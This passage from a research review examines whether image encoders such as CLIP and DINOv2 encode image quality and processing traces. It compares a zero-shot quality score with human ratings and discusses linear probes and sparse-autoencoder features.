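This formula has a simpler form. Two vectors with the same mean, spread and number of entries have the same length, so their sum lies exactly halfway between them. If θ is the angle between F and T̂, then

DDR = 1 − cos(θ/2)

An angle of 100 degrees gives a score of 0.36, and an angle of 80 degrees gives 0.23. The score is low when the picture's vector already points towards "blurry". This version never degrades the picture, so it works much like a linear probe whose weights come from two phrases instead of labelled examples.

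Wu and colleagues score overall quality by averaging the responses for colour, noise, blur and exposure. The table gives this score's rank correlation with human ratings on eight collections. The last column gives the best of nine other methods that are also not trained on human ratings.

| Collection | Degradations | DDR | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIQ | Artificial | 0.83 | 0.80 |
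| LIVE | Artificial | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| TID2013 | Artificial | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| KADID | Artificial | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| KonIQ | Real | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| LIVE in the Wild | Real | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| CID2013 | Real | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| SPAQ | Real | 0.72 | 0.71 |

DDR does best on seven of the eight collections, sometimes by a small margin, but five of the other methods score higher on LIVE. A correlation of about 0.6 leaves many disagreements with human judgments, so CLIP's vector contains useful but incomplete information about quality.

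It is less clear that the individual directions measure what their names suggest. On CSIQ, the blur response has a correlation of 0.73 with a separate measure of sharpness, but the colour and exposure responses correlate with it almost as strongly, at 0.72 and 0.70. This may be partly because every pair of phrases contrasts "low-quality" with "high-quality". All the directions could therefore share a general quality component, with only a small part specific to blur or colour. Repeating the comparison without the quality words would test this.

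Larger versions of CLIP did not reliably do better. On CSIQ, the correlation fell from 0.83 with the standard encoder to 0.62 with the largest convolutional one, but on LIVE in the Wild it rose slightly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that encoders like CLIP may focus on content and be limited in representing degradations.

### One unit or many small shifts?

DDR and the probes in Ramos and colleagues' experiments both combine all the numbers in a vector, so they could succeed even if no single unit responded noticeably to image quality.

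Suppose compression shifts each of 768 units by a tenth of its standard deviation, and the units otherwise vary independently and follow a normal distribution. A threshold on one unit would separate compressed from uncompressed pictures with 52% accuracy. Adding up all 768 units multiplies the shift by 768 but the random variation by only √768, or about 28. The two groups then lie about 2.8 standard deviations apart, and a threshold on the sum would separate them with about 92% accuracy.

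At the other extreme, a single unit could carry the whole signal, and the probe would give that unit a large weight. The probe could be highly accurate in either case. Inspecting the weights might not show which case holds, because a probe can also give a unit weight to cancel variation caused by the picture's subject. Measuring how well each unit identifies the processing by itself would be more direct.

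### What sparse autoencoders reveal about CLIP and DINOv2

If the signal is spread across units, a sparse autoencoder might still capture it in one feature. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives some reason to expect this. The pictures that most strongly activate an original unit in CLIP often have little in common. The autoencoder's features correspond more closely to single attributes, such as blond hair, a background of land or water, or text written across the picture.

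In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on all 40 layers of a large DINOv2 to test whether features match groups of related categories, such as whales or woodwind instruments. For each feature, they found the smallest group in a standard hierarchy that contained every category the feature responded to. The feature's coverage is the share of categories in that group that it responds to. For example, a feature that responds to three of four kinds of whale has a coverage of 0.75.

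Only 479 of 491,520 autoencoder features (about 0.1%) had a coverage above 0.99. However, none of DINOv2's 61,440 original units did, and only six of 491,520 random directions did. The autoencoders therefore found features for meaningful groups that the original units did not provide.

Coverage is a poor measure for finding features that respond to image quality. A blur feature might respond to 60 unrelated categories whose photographs are often slightly blurry. The smallest group containing all of them could be the full set of 1,000 ImageNet categories, which would give a coverage of 0.06. Olson and colleagues found many features in DINOv2's 24th layer that respond to large numbers of dissimilar categories. Some of these could be responding to blur or noise, but they could also be responding to colour or to nothing consistent.

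In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) sorted CLIP's features without using object categories. They took two overlapping crops of a photograph, shifted by one patch, and compared where each feature was active in the shared area. Local features stayed on the same content, while global features moved unpredictably. The pixels in the shared area were identical, so global features must depend more on the surrounding picture.

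Ro and colleagues then removed each group from CLIP's final patch vectors and trained new linear probes on what remained. The table gives the results for one of three versions of CLIP. Segmentation means labelling each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, and its score measures how much the predicted regions overlap with the correct ones.

| Features removed | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Error in estimating distance |
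|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| Local | 64.9% | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| Global | 75.5% | 26.0 | 0.862 |

Removing the local features more than halved the segmentation score. But in the version of CLIP with the largest input, removing either group of features raised classification accuracy, perhaps because the remaining features were easier for a linear probe to use.

This is a causal test, but it removes thousands of features at once, and none of its tasks concerns image quality. Repeating it with a probe for JPEG compression would show which group carries the traces that Ramos and colleagues found. They could be in either group, because compression affects the whole picture but an encoder could register it separately in each patch.

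A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no sparse-autoencoder feature for blur, noise, compression or low resolution that had passed a controlled test. Such features may exist in work the search missed, or among the thousands of features nobody has labelled. The evidence so far shows only that quality and processing can be decoded from the whole vector of current image encoders.

### Why ordinary labels could miss a quality feature

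Labels based on a feature's top pictures work poorly for processing that people can't see. Ramos and colleagues chose many of their processing settings because the changes are subtle or imperceptible. A feature that responded perfectly to JPEG quality 75 might have top pictures of a dog, a bridge and a bowl of soup, and a person would probably conclude that it had no clear meaning.

Automated labels can have the same problem. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model could explain features from DINOv2, SigLIP and another vision transformer. They divided each picture into a grid of 16 patches and had a captioning model describe each patch. A language model received the captions and a feature's activations for five pictures and proposed what the feature responded to. It then used that explanation to predict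 the feature's activations for ten other pictures from their captions.

The score for each feature is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. Chiaburu and colleagues tried 27 combinations of autoencoder, encoder and picture collection, and the average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Other common measures of interpretability, such as the similarity among pictures that activate a feature, did not agree with this score or reliably with each other. A good result on one measure is therefore weak evidence that people can understand a feature.

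The features may be meaningful despite their low scores. Chiaburu and colleagues note that captions leave out visual information and that the captioning model's mistakes affect the score. They instructed the model to describe texture, shapes and colours, so a caption might mention a blurry patch but probably wouldn't mention the interpolation method. A feature that tracked interpolation exactly could therefore score close to zero.

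Their check against human judgment was also small. Sixteen people rated pictures for two features, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 pictures, the scores based on the language model's predictions correlated at 0.62 with those based on people's predictions (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

Researchers could search for quality features without captions by measuring each feature's tuning curves for blur, noise and compression. They could then test the candidates by changing them. If a feature represents compression, setting it to the same value for every picture should make equally compressed pictures less likely to be neighbours.

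The feature should also reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, since a single run might produce it by chance. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) examines this problem for object-recognition encoders including DINOv2 and SigLIP, and uses autoencoders with random feature directions as a control. The same control would help show whether an apparent blur feature is more than a chance match among thousands of candidates.
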